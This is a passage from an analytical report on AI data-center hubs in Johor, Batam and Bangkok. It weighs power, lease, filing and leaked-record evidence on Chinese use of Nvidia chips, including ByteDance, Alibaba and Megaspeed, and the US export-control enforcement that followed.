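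Dublin and Northern Virginia grew up around ordinary internet services, while Johor's boom came after the United States restricted chip sales to China. That timing fits the theory that Chinese demand moved to Johor, but an AI boom without any export controls would have produced similar growth, so the dates can't distinguish the two causes. BIS announced its controls on October 7, 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, less than eight weeks later. Chandler credits ChatGPT with setting off the investment frenzy in Malaysia.

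Dublin differs from Johor more clearly in how much outsiders know about the customers. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta run large data centers in Ireland under their own names, so an analyst can assign much of the Irish load to particular companies. In Johor, much of the space belongs to colocation operators that keep their tenants' names private, so the same calculation leaves hundreds of megawatts with no identified customer.

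## Who uses the remaining capacity

Meter readings can't show whether the electricity left over after subtracting local demand serves a Chinese AI company, an American one or a video platform with millions of Indonesian users. Companies' announcements often don't identify the users either. In October 2026 the neocloud Aolani signed letters of intent for 500 MW in Malaysia, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for DayOne's ten newer buildings at Nusajaya. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) describes the customers as "global hyperscalers and AI-native companies", along with local demand, and these categories are broad enough to include almost anyone.

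Malaysia doesn't require data centers to disclose their end users, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 GW serves the Chinese market. That would be 700 MW, but the estimate gives no names or method, and it presumably includes ordinary computing and Chinese tenants whose presence is public. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and caps their Chinese business at 49% of the services they offer. Private companies therefore hold records of users, but outsiders see them mainly when a company borrows money, sells shares or suffers a leak.

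### Records and witnesses

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how directly they show use, starting with the most direct.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff testimony | Who ran work on the chips, if the witness saw it | Whether the witness is right, and how many chips |
| Cloud contract | Who ordered computing, how much and for how long | Whether the supplier delivered it, and whether the customer resold it |
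| Lease | Who rents space in a particular building | Whose work the tenant's servers do |
| Operator's filing | How much revenue comes from its largest customers | Which buildings they use, and often their names |
| Loan document | Who financed or pledged the equipment | Who uses it |
| Job advertisement | That somebody needs staff for a kind of equipment | Nearly everything else |

An engineer who operated the servers knows more about their use than a lawyer who drafted the lease. But journalists' witnesses are usually anonymous and may have a grudge or a faulty memory, and their accounts are harder to check than a signed contract. The best-supported cases have both a witness and a document that the witness did not help write.

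Job advertisements are weak evidence because many employers could have placed the same one. A Chinese tenant could advertise for a Mandarin-speaking engineer to maintain Nvidia servers in Johor, but so could a Malaysian or Singaporean company, since Mandarin is common in both countries.

Loan documents reveal little about how hardware is used, but they can describe the hardware itself in detail because a lender wants to know what it could seize. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* that a company called Shuoyao had pledged the GB300 rack in Shanghai that Bloomberg traced to Gigabyte. Satellite images could not have located an individual rack. Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

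A filing can identify a customer even when the operator omits the parent company's name. The British neocloud Nscale did not mention ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in its filing for a US share sale. But a supporting document listed Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary, as a significant customer (Morales 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). Spring accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina 2026) puts the rented capacity at 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway. These chips need only about 5 MW, too little to stand out in satellite images, but their computing power is roughly seven times the current threshold for the American remote-access rule.

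### ByteDance and DayOne

ByteDance also seems to be the largest customer of DayOne, which owns the Nusajaya campus. DayOne published the prospectus for its planned US listing on October 5, 2026. *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷* (郑, 2026) reports that one customer provided 69.4% of DayOne's revenue in 2025 and 69.2% in the first half of 2026. The prospectus describes the customer as a technology company with a leading global short-video platform. The Information reported that this was ByteDance, and few other companies fit the description.

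The prospectus also allows a rough estimate in megawatts. Tenants were paying for 666 MW across all of DayOne's markets at the end of June. If they all paid the same price per megawatt, the largest customer had about 460 MW. The same share of the 390 MW that DayOne had reported in service in Johor that January would be 270 MW, which is more than the 220 MW of IT power behind the middle estimate of Johor's excess. One tenant could therefore account for the entire excess if it used the space for AI.

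Whether it does is unclear. By September 2026, ByteDance had booked 838 MW at DayOne sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for its video and e-commerce businesses, according to *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克* (杨, 2026). That figure includes space DayOne has yet to deliver and is not broken down by country. Such platforms need ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and many of their users live in Southeast Asia. DayOne's second-largest customer, with about 15% of revenue, is the American company Oracle, which itself rents out computing, so the users behind that share are Oracle's customers.

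DayOne has disclosed that it depends on a short-video company, which press reports identify as ByteDance. ByteDance may be using the Johor halls to train large models, but this has not been confirmed. Renting the space was lawful. The legality of the servers is harder to judge because DayOne's tenants bring their own. Under the 2023 headquarters test, suppliers needed a license to send controlled chips to a ByteDance subsidiary, but generally not to a Singaporean neocloud that rented them to ByteDance. The controls generally did not cover ordinary servers. Without a published list of the equipment and its owners, the filing gives no reason to conclude that anyone broke a rule.

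### Alibaba's Singapore unit and Megaspeed

The evidence about Alibaba is more detailed. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears repeatedly in the internal Megaspeed records that Reuters obtained. The Straits Times lists these entries:

| Entry | Systems or computing power | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly computing services | Not stated | $14–16 million each | Late 2024 |
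| Refundable deposit | 615 systems | $2.12 billion | March 2025 |
| Refundable deposit | 440 Blackwell systems | $1.52 billion | March 2025 |
| Supplementary agreement | 44,820 petaflops | $1.1 billion | Delivery due by February 28, 2026 |
| Agreement | 2,248 systems | $445 million | Not stated |
| Indonesian project | 625 systems | About $340 million | Not stated |

The two March 2025 entries amend an agreement that runs until March 2028. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) calls the second an order rather than a deposit. The amounts can't simply be added up, because some entries may cover the same systems.

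Some of these numbers match Megaspeed's hardware purchases. The 2,248 systems in the $445 million agreement equal the number of H200 servers in one of its orders from the Californian supplier Aivres. The supplementary agreement matches another order. One GB300 rack performs about 180 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) on 16-bit numbers, so

44,820 / 180 = 249

which is exactly the number of GB300 "modules" that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered in July 2025. One such match might be a coincidence, but two make it very likely that Megaspeed bought this equipment with Apex in mind.

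Both March 2025 entries work out to about $3.45 million per system, a little more than Megaspeed was to pay for each GB300 rack. If these systems were also racks of 72 chips and the entries don't overlap, the systems contained about 76,000 Blackwells in total. According to customs records, Megaspeed had imported at least 68,000 by November 2025. Alibaba may therefore have been the intended customer for nearly all of Megaspeed's imported Blackwells, including those whose location is in doubt.

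Apex's deposits would also have covered roughly the full price of the hardware. *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a consistent account that two people gave The New York Times. They said Alibaba would commit to being a customer, and Megaspeed would use that commitment to raise money, buy chips and place them in other companies' data centers, where Alibaba and its customers could use them remotely. Five people told the newspaper that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at YTL's data center in Johor.

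Separate corporate records confirm a financial tie. They show that Speedmatrix pledged equipment and related rights to Apex under an agreement of June 18, 2024 (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). The pledge was still active on November 11, 2026. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit from a fall in Nvidia's share price, had alleged in May that Alibaba channeled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper's motive is a reason for caution, but the records Reuters later saw are consistent with its allegation.

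The pledge establishes that Apex had a claim on Speedmatrix's equipment, and the internal records show that Megaspeed logged very large deals with Apex, but neither proves use. Reuters could not establish which deals the companies carried out or who used the computing, and the documents do not show any hardware reaching China. The five witnesses are the best evidence that Alibaba actually used the computing. Two people also told The New York Times that smugglers sometimes took chips meant for such data centers into China, which is a much more serious allegation with less support.

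Renting the chips remotely was generally lawful before November 19, 2026. The size of the deposits complicates this, because a customer that pays for the hardware in advance looks rather like its buyer. If Megaspeed was acquiring chips on Alibaba's behalf, US authorities could argue that the sales needed licenses under the 2023 headquarters test. Megaspeed could answer that it owned the chips, was headquartered in Singapore and sold a service. Nobody has published a ruling on this, and Reuters could not determine whether the companies obtained any licenses they needed.

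### The hard drives

The third case involves far fewer chips, but it offers the clearest account of what a Chinese company was doing with them. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build AI models on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips and take the finished models home.

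If the servers held eight H100s each, together they had 2,400 chips and needed about 3.5 MW of power. An analyst with satellite images or grid records would almost certainly have missed them. Someone monitoring internet traffic might have missed them too, because the engineers carried the data by hand.

The story depends on the newspaper's reporting. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) quotes Malaysia's trade ministry as "verifying the matter" to see whether anyone had broken a domestic law, which neither confirms nor denies the story. The ministry added that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law. On the facts reported, the rental was generally lawful under US rules if the servers' owner was not a Chinese company, even though the data was flown in. The same rental would need a license today because it is about three times the size at which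 the remote-access rule applies.

### What each side maintains

American officials object both to chips leaving the hubs and to Chinese companies using them there. On November 23, 2026, the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex over concerns that they might divert advanced computing equipment to unauthorized users. The blacklisting is a judgment about risk and doesn't show that either company diverted any chips. According to AsiaOne, Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Alibaba has also called claims of military work "groundless".

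Malaysia's trade ministry has been more concerned with hardware leaving the country than with who uses it there. In 2025 it said that data centers were "free to make their own commercial decisions", but that nobody was allowed to circumvent export controls. On November 10, 2026, the trade minister said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had made a formal request. Three days later, according to Teoh, the ministry clarified that it had not cleared any company and was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips. The two November statements are compatible, but the first made Speedmatrix's position sound much better.

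Nvidia says its policy is to follow the Commerce and Treasury Departments' lists of sanctioned companies and prohibited users. Its 49% cap also implies that it regarded some remote use by Chinese companies as legitimate business. China's government says it requires Chinese companies to obey local law and opposes what it calls coercion of other countries to limit their cooperation with China. These positions hardly conflicted on renting computing capacity before November 2026, because nearly everyone agreed that renting was generally legal. The factual dispute is whether chips were sent to China.

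### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, helps show how much each kind of evidence should count. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Take one large AI hall in Johor and the hypothesis that a Chinese company is its main user but the operator hasn't disclosed this. Odds are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% means odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. New evidence changes them as follows:

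New odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose an analyst learns that the hall has more capacity than local customers need. Suppose also that this is true of 90% of halls with an undisclosed Chinese user and 70% of the others. The finding then raises the odds that the hall has such a user by a factor of 0.9 / 0.7, or only about 1.3. The 70% figure is high because many other companies want capacity in Malaysia. OpenAI has signed up as an anchor customer at two Malaysian sites (Wang 2026, *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity*), and Microsoft and Google are driving the next wave of AI capacity there (Lee 2026, *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows*).

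Now suppose the analyst finds a lease for the hall in the name of a neocloud whose largest known customer is Chinese. If analysts would find such a lease for 30% of the halls with an undisclosed Chinese user but only 3% of the others, finding one multiplies the odds that this hall has such a user by 10.

| Starting probability | After finding excess capacity | After also finding the lease |
|---|---|---|
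| 10% | 13% | 59% |
| 30% | 36% | 85% |
| 50% | 56% | 93% |

Excess capacity barely changes the result in any row, while the lease raises even a skeptic's 10% estimate to above 50%. The factor of 10 for the lease depends on who signed it. A ByteDance subsidiary would justify a much larger factor, while a neocloud with customers worldwide might justify one close to 1.

A large substation, a big power reservation and rows of chillers all follow from the same decision to build a large data center, so they are not independent signs of excess and should not each raise the odds by a factor of 1.3. The table's results are probabilities of Chinese use, not of an offense.

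### The remote-access rule as a test of Chinese demand

The effects of the rule that came into force on November 19, 2026, are further evidence of who uses the capacity. If Chinese customers filled much of it, restricting them should leave halls without tenants and make lenders wary. There are signs of both, but several other events at the time could also explain them.

Malaysian banking executives told Teoh that lenders had delayed about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers. They expected the delays to last up to six months, until Washington's plans became clear. The article appeared on November 13, before the rule took effect, so the banks were reacting to the Megaspeed scandal and the controls they expected. YTL Power's shares lost an eighth of their value that week as investors tried to guess how much the company depended on Megaspeed.

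A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data-center project went further, telling Mustaffa that up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity "may not happen" because of the new rules. The same unnamed source said that operators had earmarked half of their contracted power for Chinese clients, so both figures probably reflect one estimate. The region's planned capacity is four times its operating capacity, so some of the signed projects might never have been built anyway. Without knowing how many signed projects normally fail, we can't attribute every cancellation to the rules.

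Rental prices reflect actual demand more closely because they are for chips that companies can already use. Ronit Jain, who runs the computing exchange Liquid Compute, said that Asian neoclouds selling to Tencent and other Chinese companies had excess capacity and were trying to place it with American customers. His company's index for renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, according to Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. The price had dropped 7% but was still 58% higher than a year earlier. New B300 orders were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, which doesn't suggest a general surplus. Jain also has a commercial interest in matching spare capacity with new buyers.

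His account suggests that Chinese companies were important customers. The modest fall in price suggests that other customers may be able to replace them, though a few days under the new rule is too short to tell. An operator with mostly Chinese tenants today could still stay in business without them.

Financing had also become harder for reasons largely unrelated to China. The Australian company Firmus shelved a share sale of about $5 billion on October 9, although it had OpenAI as an anchor customer in Malaysia. Investors worried about its debts and short record, according to 郑. Later that month DayOne was considering cutting its own offering from as much as $5 billion to between $2.5 billion and $3 billion. 钛媒体's *受数据中心及市场担忧影响，DayOne据悉暂缓美国IPO计划* (2026) reports that DayOne put the listing on hold in November because investors doubted that the high valuations of AI infrastructure could last.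 Its dependence on one probable Chinese customer can't have helped, but lenders were still willing to accept that in mid-October, when seven banks had just lent it another RM15 billion for Johor.

Local opposition was also growing. In July, months before the rule, a data-center complex in southern Johor drew protests that were the first of their kind in Malaysia, according to *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data center build-out* (Jim and Azhar, 2026).

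A chip shortage is the hardest effect to separate from lost Chinese demand. The new American license requirement for chips going to Malaysia also affects most buyers with no link to China. *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026) cites an industry source who said Nvidia had informed Dell and Supermicro of a temporary halt to server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. If so, a hall with a Singaporean tenant could stand empty for the same reason as one with a Chinese tenant. A Malaysian investment banker similarly told Teoh that operators say demand still exceeds supply, but they can't sell computing if the chips don't arrive.

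Comparing projects would be more informative than adding up the delays. If data-center companies with many Chinese clients have trouble borrowing while similar ones with American tenants don't, dependence on Chinese demand is the likely reason. Yicai Global reports that lenders, citing due diligence, held up a loan extension for a company with a Malaysian data center and many Chinese clients, but one loan isn't enough to show a pattern.

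TNB's meters could provide a better test after February 17, 2027, when the grace period for existing services ends. If half of the 1.4 GW serves the Chinese market and those customers have to leave, about 700 MW of load should disappear or pass to new tenants. A small change would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the estimate of half was too high, that operators quickly found other customers, or that the Chinese customers stayed lawfully, under licenses or the exemption for recommender systems.

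## Batam, Bangkok and other hubs with thinner records

Malaysia's grid company and ministers publish enough data for outsiders to debate Johor's load. In Indonesia and Thailand, analysts have to piece together evidence from a few grid totals, company announcements and leaked purchase records. Batam is the best documented hub in these two countries, partly because its grid is small.

### What Batam publishes

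Fadli (2026), in *Batam data center expansion threatens water, electricity supplies*, counts at least 16 new data centers on the island at various stages. BP Batam, which runs the free-trade zone, puts their combined IT power at 1.47 GW, according to Ahmadi (2026), in *Data Center Butuh Listrik Super Jumbo*. That total includes operating sites, committed investments and plans, without a breakdown.

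The island's grid company, PLN Batam, provides better evidence. It supplies Batam and the neighboring island of Bintan. It reported a peak load of 756.5 MW in May 2026 and a supply capability of 880.5 MW in July. *PLN Batam Bantah Blackout Dipicu Tes Data Center* (Widodo, 2026) reports that, after a blackout in October, the company denied that a data-center test had caused it and gave a load of about 780 MW against a supply of 930 MW. The grid therefore had about 150 MW to spare, enough for roughly 107 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4. Developers could not have switched on much more than that without new power stations or their own generators, whatever they had built by then. Antara's *Batam tambah pasokan listrik 300 MW dukung investasi* reports that gas-fired projects are adding 300 MW.

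PLN Batam has also named some of its large customers, which TNB rarely does. *PLN Batam Siapkan Tambahan Listrik 2.070 MW* (Alfian, 2026) lists supply agreements for 2 × 511 megavolt-amperes (MVA) with DayOne and 2 × 305 MVA with EGS. The local newspaper Batam Pos reported that Altiva Identity Datacenter signed for 2 × 345 MVA in July. One MVA of capacity yields perhaps 0.85 megawatts of usable power.

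It matters a great deal what "2 ×" means. If each customer has two feeds and the second is only a backup, the three agreements come to

(511 + 305 + 345) × 0.85 ≈ 990 MW

The total is about 1,970 MW if the customers can use both feeds fully at once, but the second feed is more likely a backup. Widodo (2026), in *Tinjau Ulang Rencana Ekspor Listrik ke Singapura*, cites a lecturer who puts supply commitments to Batam's data centers at nearly 1,000 MW. PLN Batam also expects peak load from all its customers to grow by only about 1,700 MW between 2026 and 2035, from 841 to 2,540 MW, so three data-center companies could hardly add 1,970 MW on their own.

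The same forecast casts doubt on BP Batam's total of 1.47 GW of IT power. At a PUE of 1.4, that would need 2,060 MW from the grid, so PLN Batam apparently doesn't expect all of it to be running at full power even in 2035. BP Batam expects data centers to pass half of Batam's peak load in 2029. If the peak grows steadily until then, they would then draw at least 600 to 700 MW, including 430 to 500 MW for the computers.

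Much less is running now. Epoch AI provides the clearest independent estimate, which puts Oracle's site in Batam at 72 MW of IT power. If all of that is in use, the site draws about 100 MW, or an eighth of the load on the two islands. The load figures for May and October differ by only about 24 MW, so a second site of that size probably did not start up in between.

Photographs provide little evidence so far. An aerial picture from June 16, 2026, in Shangbao Indonesia's *印尼巴淡数据中心扩张* (2026) confirms that construction was under way at Nongsa Digital Park, a special economic zone on the island, but nobody seems to have published a series of satellite images covering all of Batam. BP Batam's list of individual approvals and the metered load of Batam's data centers also appear to be unpublished. National statistics don't fill these gaps. Shangbao Indonesia also reports that Java and nearby areas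 have almost 99% of Indonesia's connected data-center capacity. That would leave hardly any room for Oracle's site, so the figure may exclude PLN Batam's customers.

The largest announced project is a 360 MW campus planned by the Australian neocloud Firmus and DayOne. It is due to receive up to 170,000 Nvidia chips, starting in 2027 (Soeriaatmadja 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). That is about 2,100 watts per chip, close to Epoch AI's figure for a B200 with its overheads, which suggests that the 360 MW is IT power. At a PUE of 1.2, the campus would need 432 MW from the grid, and one of DayOne's two feeds would provide about 434 MW. The match may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with DayOne having signed for the power to supply this campus, with the second feed as a backup. Firmus has since shelved its share sale, so the 2027 date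 is doubtful.

### Megaspeed's Indonesian project

The available evidence suggests that the 625 systems in Megaspeed's Indonesian project, worth about $340 million, were meant for Java rather than Batam, although Batam is close to the company's headquarters in Singapore. The Straits Times does not give a site for the project.

Megaspeed's subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International Indonesia, works from another company's office in South Jakarta. An employee there told Soeriaatmadja that Megaspeed also rents space in the Jababeka industrial estate, 45 kilometers east of Jakarta, in a facility owned by the data-center operator PT HDC. Jababeka is therefore the most likely location for the 625 systems, though no published document places them there.

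At $544,000 each, the systems cost too little to be 72-chip racks, which Megaspeed was buying for $3.2 million apiece, unless the price covered only a short rental. If they were eight-chip servers, the project had 5,000 chips and needed 7 MW if the chips were H200s or 10 MW if they were B200s. A tenant could fit them in part of an ordinary data center.

Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's premises earlier in 2026, after the FBI asked for help in tracing Nvidia chips. A senior official, speaking anonymously, told Soeriaatmadja that officers found server racks but no AI chips, and that the racks seemed never to have been unpacked. It is unclear whether the racks were at the office or at Jababeka. Empty racks in the rented data hall would be much stronger evidence than empty racks at the office that the chips had never been installed. PT HDC's electricity bills could help settle whether they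 were, because 5,000 working chips would have used several megawatts around the clock.

The official also alleged that most of the Nvidia hardware bought by Megaspeed's companies had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's 2025 inspections, which found the equivalent of 86,000 of the 136,000 imported chips at Megaspeed's sites, mostly in Malaysia. Either the official overstated Indonesia's share, many chips moved after the inspections, or Nvidia's count was wrong. A private jet is also an unlikely way to move whole servers in bulk. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 625 of them (5,000 chips) would weigh about 80 tonnes, or dozens of loads for a large business jet. Smugglers could carry many more chips per flight if they removed the processor boards and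 took only those.

The US blacklist places PT Megaspeed under Malaysia (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Malaysia's trade ministry responded that the company was not an entity, data-center operator or data-center tenant there (Tan, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). An analyst who used the blacklist to locate the company's chips would put them in the wrong country.

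### The 85 racks for Bangkok

Megaspeed's Thai unit agreed to buy $22 million of non-Nvidia components for 85 racks of GB200 servers, which it planned to install at a Bangkok data center in April 2025. At 72 chips per rack, the racks would hold 6,120 chips. Reuters could not establish whether the purchase went through, and the name of the data center has not been made public.

One Bangkok operator, ETIX Everywhere, makes a tempting candidate. The Nation's *ETIX Launches Thailand's First Next-Gen GPU Systems, Paving Way for AI Boom* reports that an unnamed "global partner" had installed racks there that draw 132 kilowatts each. At that rate,

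85 × 132 kW ≈ 11 MW

The building that hosted them has only 5 MW of capacity, according to ETIX Everywhere (2025), and 2 MW was still free in August 2025, so it could have been running at most 22 such racks. ETIX launched a second, 23 MW building that month. It would have had room for all 85 racks, but it launched four months after Megaspeed's planned date. Nothing connects Megaspeed to either building.

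Another project near Bangkok shows why size alone cannot identify a tenant. The Japanese neocloud DataSection plans to install 4,696 B200 chips for a US-based customer, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*. The chips would need about 10 MW, nearly the same as Megaspeed's racks.

### How the hubs compare

Thailand's totals are mostly reported in money, not power. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) values planned projects at roughly $23 billion. At Epoch AI's standard prices, that would pay for about 0.6 GW of IT power with servers or 1.9 GW without them. The article also warns that limits on selling computing to Chinese companies could hurt the industry, but it gives no figure for how much they buy.

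Individual campuses are better documented. Digital Edge and B.Grimm Power borrowed $880 million for a 100 MW campus near Bangkok, the largest loan for a Thai data center so far, according to Bloomberg's *Thai Data Center Project Gets Record $880 Million Loan* (2026). That is $8.8 million per megawatt, roughly enough to cover most of the cost of land and buildings but far too little for chips. *Gorilla Technology Plans 200MW Data Center Development in Thailand* (Oladimeji, 2026) describes a project in Korat, northeast of Bangkok, with six planned halls totaling 200 MW, of which only about 150 MW is for computers.

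The Klang Valley around Kuala Lumpur had 107 MW in 2024. Tan's newspaper counted 55 operating data centers in Malaysia in November 2026, and a Johor official counted 19 in that state. If both counts used the same definition, 36 were outside Johor. If Johor has 1,000 MW, the middle estimate, those 36 have about 370 MW in total, or 10 MW each on average, compared with more than 50 MW in Johor. Many of them are therefore near or below the size at which satellite images become unreliable.

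| Hub | Capacity | Best source | Known Chinese tenants | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | About 1,000 MW measured load (middle estimate) | TNB's load figures | ByteDance, probably; Alibaba through Megaspeed, according to witnesses | Users of most AI halls |
| Batam | 72 MW of IT power at Oracle's site; nearly 1,000 MW in supply agreements | PLN Batam | None known | Data-center load and operating total |
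| Jakarta and West Java | No reliable total for AI sites | Journalists' visits and leaked records | Alibaba, possibly, as intended customer of Megaspeed | Whether the 625 systems arrived |
| Greater Bangkok | 28 MW at ETIX; 100 MW planned by Digital Edge | Company announcements | ByteDance has booked DayOne space in Thailand, size unknown | Operating total; site of the 85 racks |
| Klang Valley | 107 MW in 2024 | AMRO | None known | Current load |

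"None known" is weak evidence that a hub has no Chinese tenants. Reporters and investigators have spent far more time on Johor, and most of what they learned about it came from leaks and a share sale, which could happen in any hub.

### Why a small hub changes the inference

Batam has about 1.3 million residents. At the rate estimated for Malaysia, their AI use would need about 3 MW of facility power. Oracle's site alone, at about 100 MW, would be about 30 times that. But any large campus there would far exceed local demand, whether its customers were Chinese, American or Singaporean. Under Bayes' rule, finding excess capacity in Batam therefore leaves the odds of an undisclosed Chinese user almost unchanged, multiplying them by almost exactly 1. The illustrative factor for Johor was only 1.3.

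Counting Singapore as local changes the answer for Oracle's site, because Singapore's estimated AI demand of about 105 MW could absorb it. That demand could not absorb the Firmus campus. Counting the rest of Indonesia might not add much demand in the short run. Soeriaatmadja reports that an Indonesian venture in Purwakarta, West Java, is due to start assembling 140 to 150 Nvidia chips in December 2026, about a thousandth of the number planned for Batam.

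Megaspeed's projects illustrate the opposite problem. The 85 racks would have had the computing power of about 15,000 H100s, roughly twenty times the current American threshold for remote access, yet would have fitted into half of ETIX's second building. Installing them would not have required clearing land, building a substation or applying for a new grid connection.

A new load is also easier to detect on a smaller grid. A new load of 10 MW is about 1.3% of the Batam-Bintan load, so PLN Batam's engineers would probably notice it even without checking the customer's meter. The same load would be too small to notice in Thailand's national demand, which peaks at more than 30,000 MW.

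### Would tighter rules in Johor move construction?

Whether a developer can escape rules by moving from Johor to Batam or Bangkok depends on which country made them. The American rule of November 2026 would still apply, because it covers Indonesia and Thailand as well as Malaysia. Its limits on serving Chinese customers apply to data centers in other countries too. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores older license requirements for several other groups of countries, which leaves developers fewer places to move.

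The Philippines is not among the five countries the rule singles out. In September, YCO Cloud (2026) announced a cluster of GB300 racks there with the neocloud Aolani. This may not be a case of displacement, because the announcement came seven weeks before the rule took effect and Aolani was expanding in Malaysia at the same time. A country that did attract displaced business might not keep its advantage for long, because the Bureau of Industry and Security can add countries to the list and threatens those that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions.

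If Johor limits water and power further, or Malaysia's planned monitoring law makes operators report their chips, Batam would be an obvious alternative for companies that want to stay near Singapore, but its grid had only 150 MW to spare in October. Thailand has asked operators to suspend 49 projects until new legislation is ready, according to *Thailand asks data center operators to suspend 49 buildouts* (Tom's Hardware). Large-scale construction therefore can't shift quickly to either place, though a few megawatts could move into existing buildings.

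A signed electricity supply agreement would be the earliest reliable sign of a new campus, well before anything shows up in satellite images. The three agreements in Batam date from July 2026 or earlier, so they belong to the baseline. A new one would be evidence of displacement mainly if the same company, or its main tenant, gave up reserved power in Johor at about the same time. DayOne is worth watching because it has sites in both places, though if it grows in both, rising demand is the more likely explanation.

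Chips that are already installed could move much sooner. Malaysian customs records might show used servers leaving for a country such as the Philippines within weeks, and power load might then fall at one site and rise at another. Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026) reports that Nvidia has told its suppliers to halt server deliveries, so new shipments are a poor guide for now.

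## How governments and suppliers act on the evidence

An estimate of chips or megawatts has no legal effect by itself. Before it leads to a decision, someone normally has to question the buyer, visit its sites and compare the chips there with the supplier's records. The table lists the usual steps.

| Step | What construction and power data contribute | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Buyers whose chips need more power than their sites have | Whether the chips are in storage, resold or diverted |
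| Questions to the operator | Specific things to ask, such as which hall runs the chips and since when | Whether the answers are true |
| Site visit | Which buildings to visit and how much should be running there | What is in the racks and boxes |
| Count of serial numbers | An upper limit on how many chips can be running | Whether these are the chips the supplier sold |
| Halt to supply | A reason for caution | Whether the suspicion is right |
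| Blacklisting | Support for a finding of risk | Whether any diversion took place |
| Prosecution | Support for other evidence, such as leases | Who moved which chips, and what they knew |

The last three steps require very different amounts of proof. A supplier can stop selling on suspicion alone. US officials can blacklist a company if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it poses a significant risk. Prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A large hosting shortfall might persuade a cautious supplier to stop selling and help to justify a blacklisting, but prosecutors would also need evidence of where the chips went to convict anyone.

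### The check of June 2025

The official response to Megaspeed followed this order only loosely. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring of possible chip diversion turned up "suspicious activity", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The department has not described that activity, so it is unclear whether power or construction data contributed to the finding. In May and June 2025, the department requested Nvidia's sales records and Nvidia halted sales to Megaspeed, months before Nvidia's staff catalogued the company's chips.

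On June 24, 2025, BIS officials visited Megaspeed and met Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), calls the visit a voluntary post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. The American departments call it an on-site "end-use check" and an "enforcement action". Neither government has published a count of chips from the visit.

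The visit probably could not have produced a full count. It seems to have taken place at the head office in Singapore, where inspectors could question executives and read invoices. But the ministry says the servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia without entering the local market, so inspectors would have had to visit data halls and warehouses there to see most of the hardware.

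Singapore's police began investigating Megaspeed on their own initiative in February 2025, and say they learned of the American interest only on the day of the check. They suspected false declarations about server purchases and wanted to know whether the servers had left Malaysia for somewhere else. The declarations filed in Singapore could not show this, so the police asked the United States and the destination countries for records. They wanted information about Supermicro in particular, but the server maker cooperated only to a limited extent. Singapore raised this with US authorities on July 7, 2025, and has asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several times since September 2025, but says it has received little.

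In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role in Megaspeed, and barred her from returning to Singapore. The police are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. The US Justice Department is leading a separate criminal investigation. After a senior-level meeting in Washington in mid-November 2026, Singapore and the US agreed to keep discussing the case (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*).

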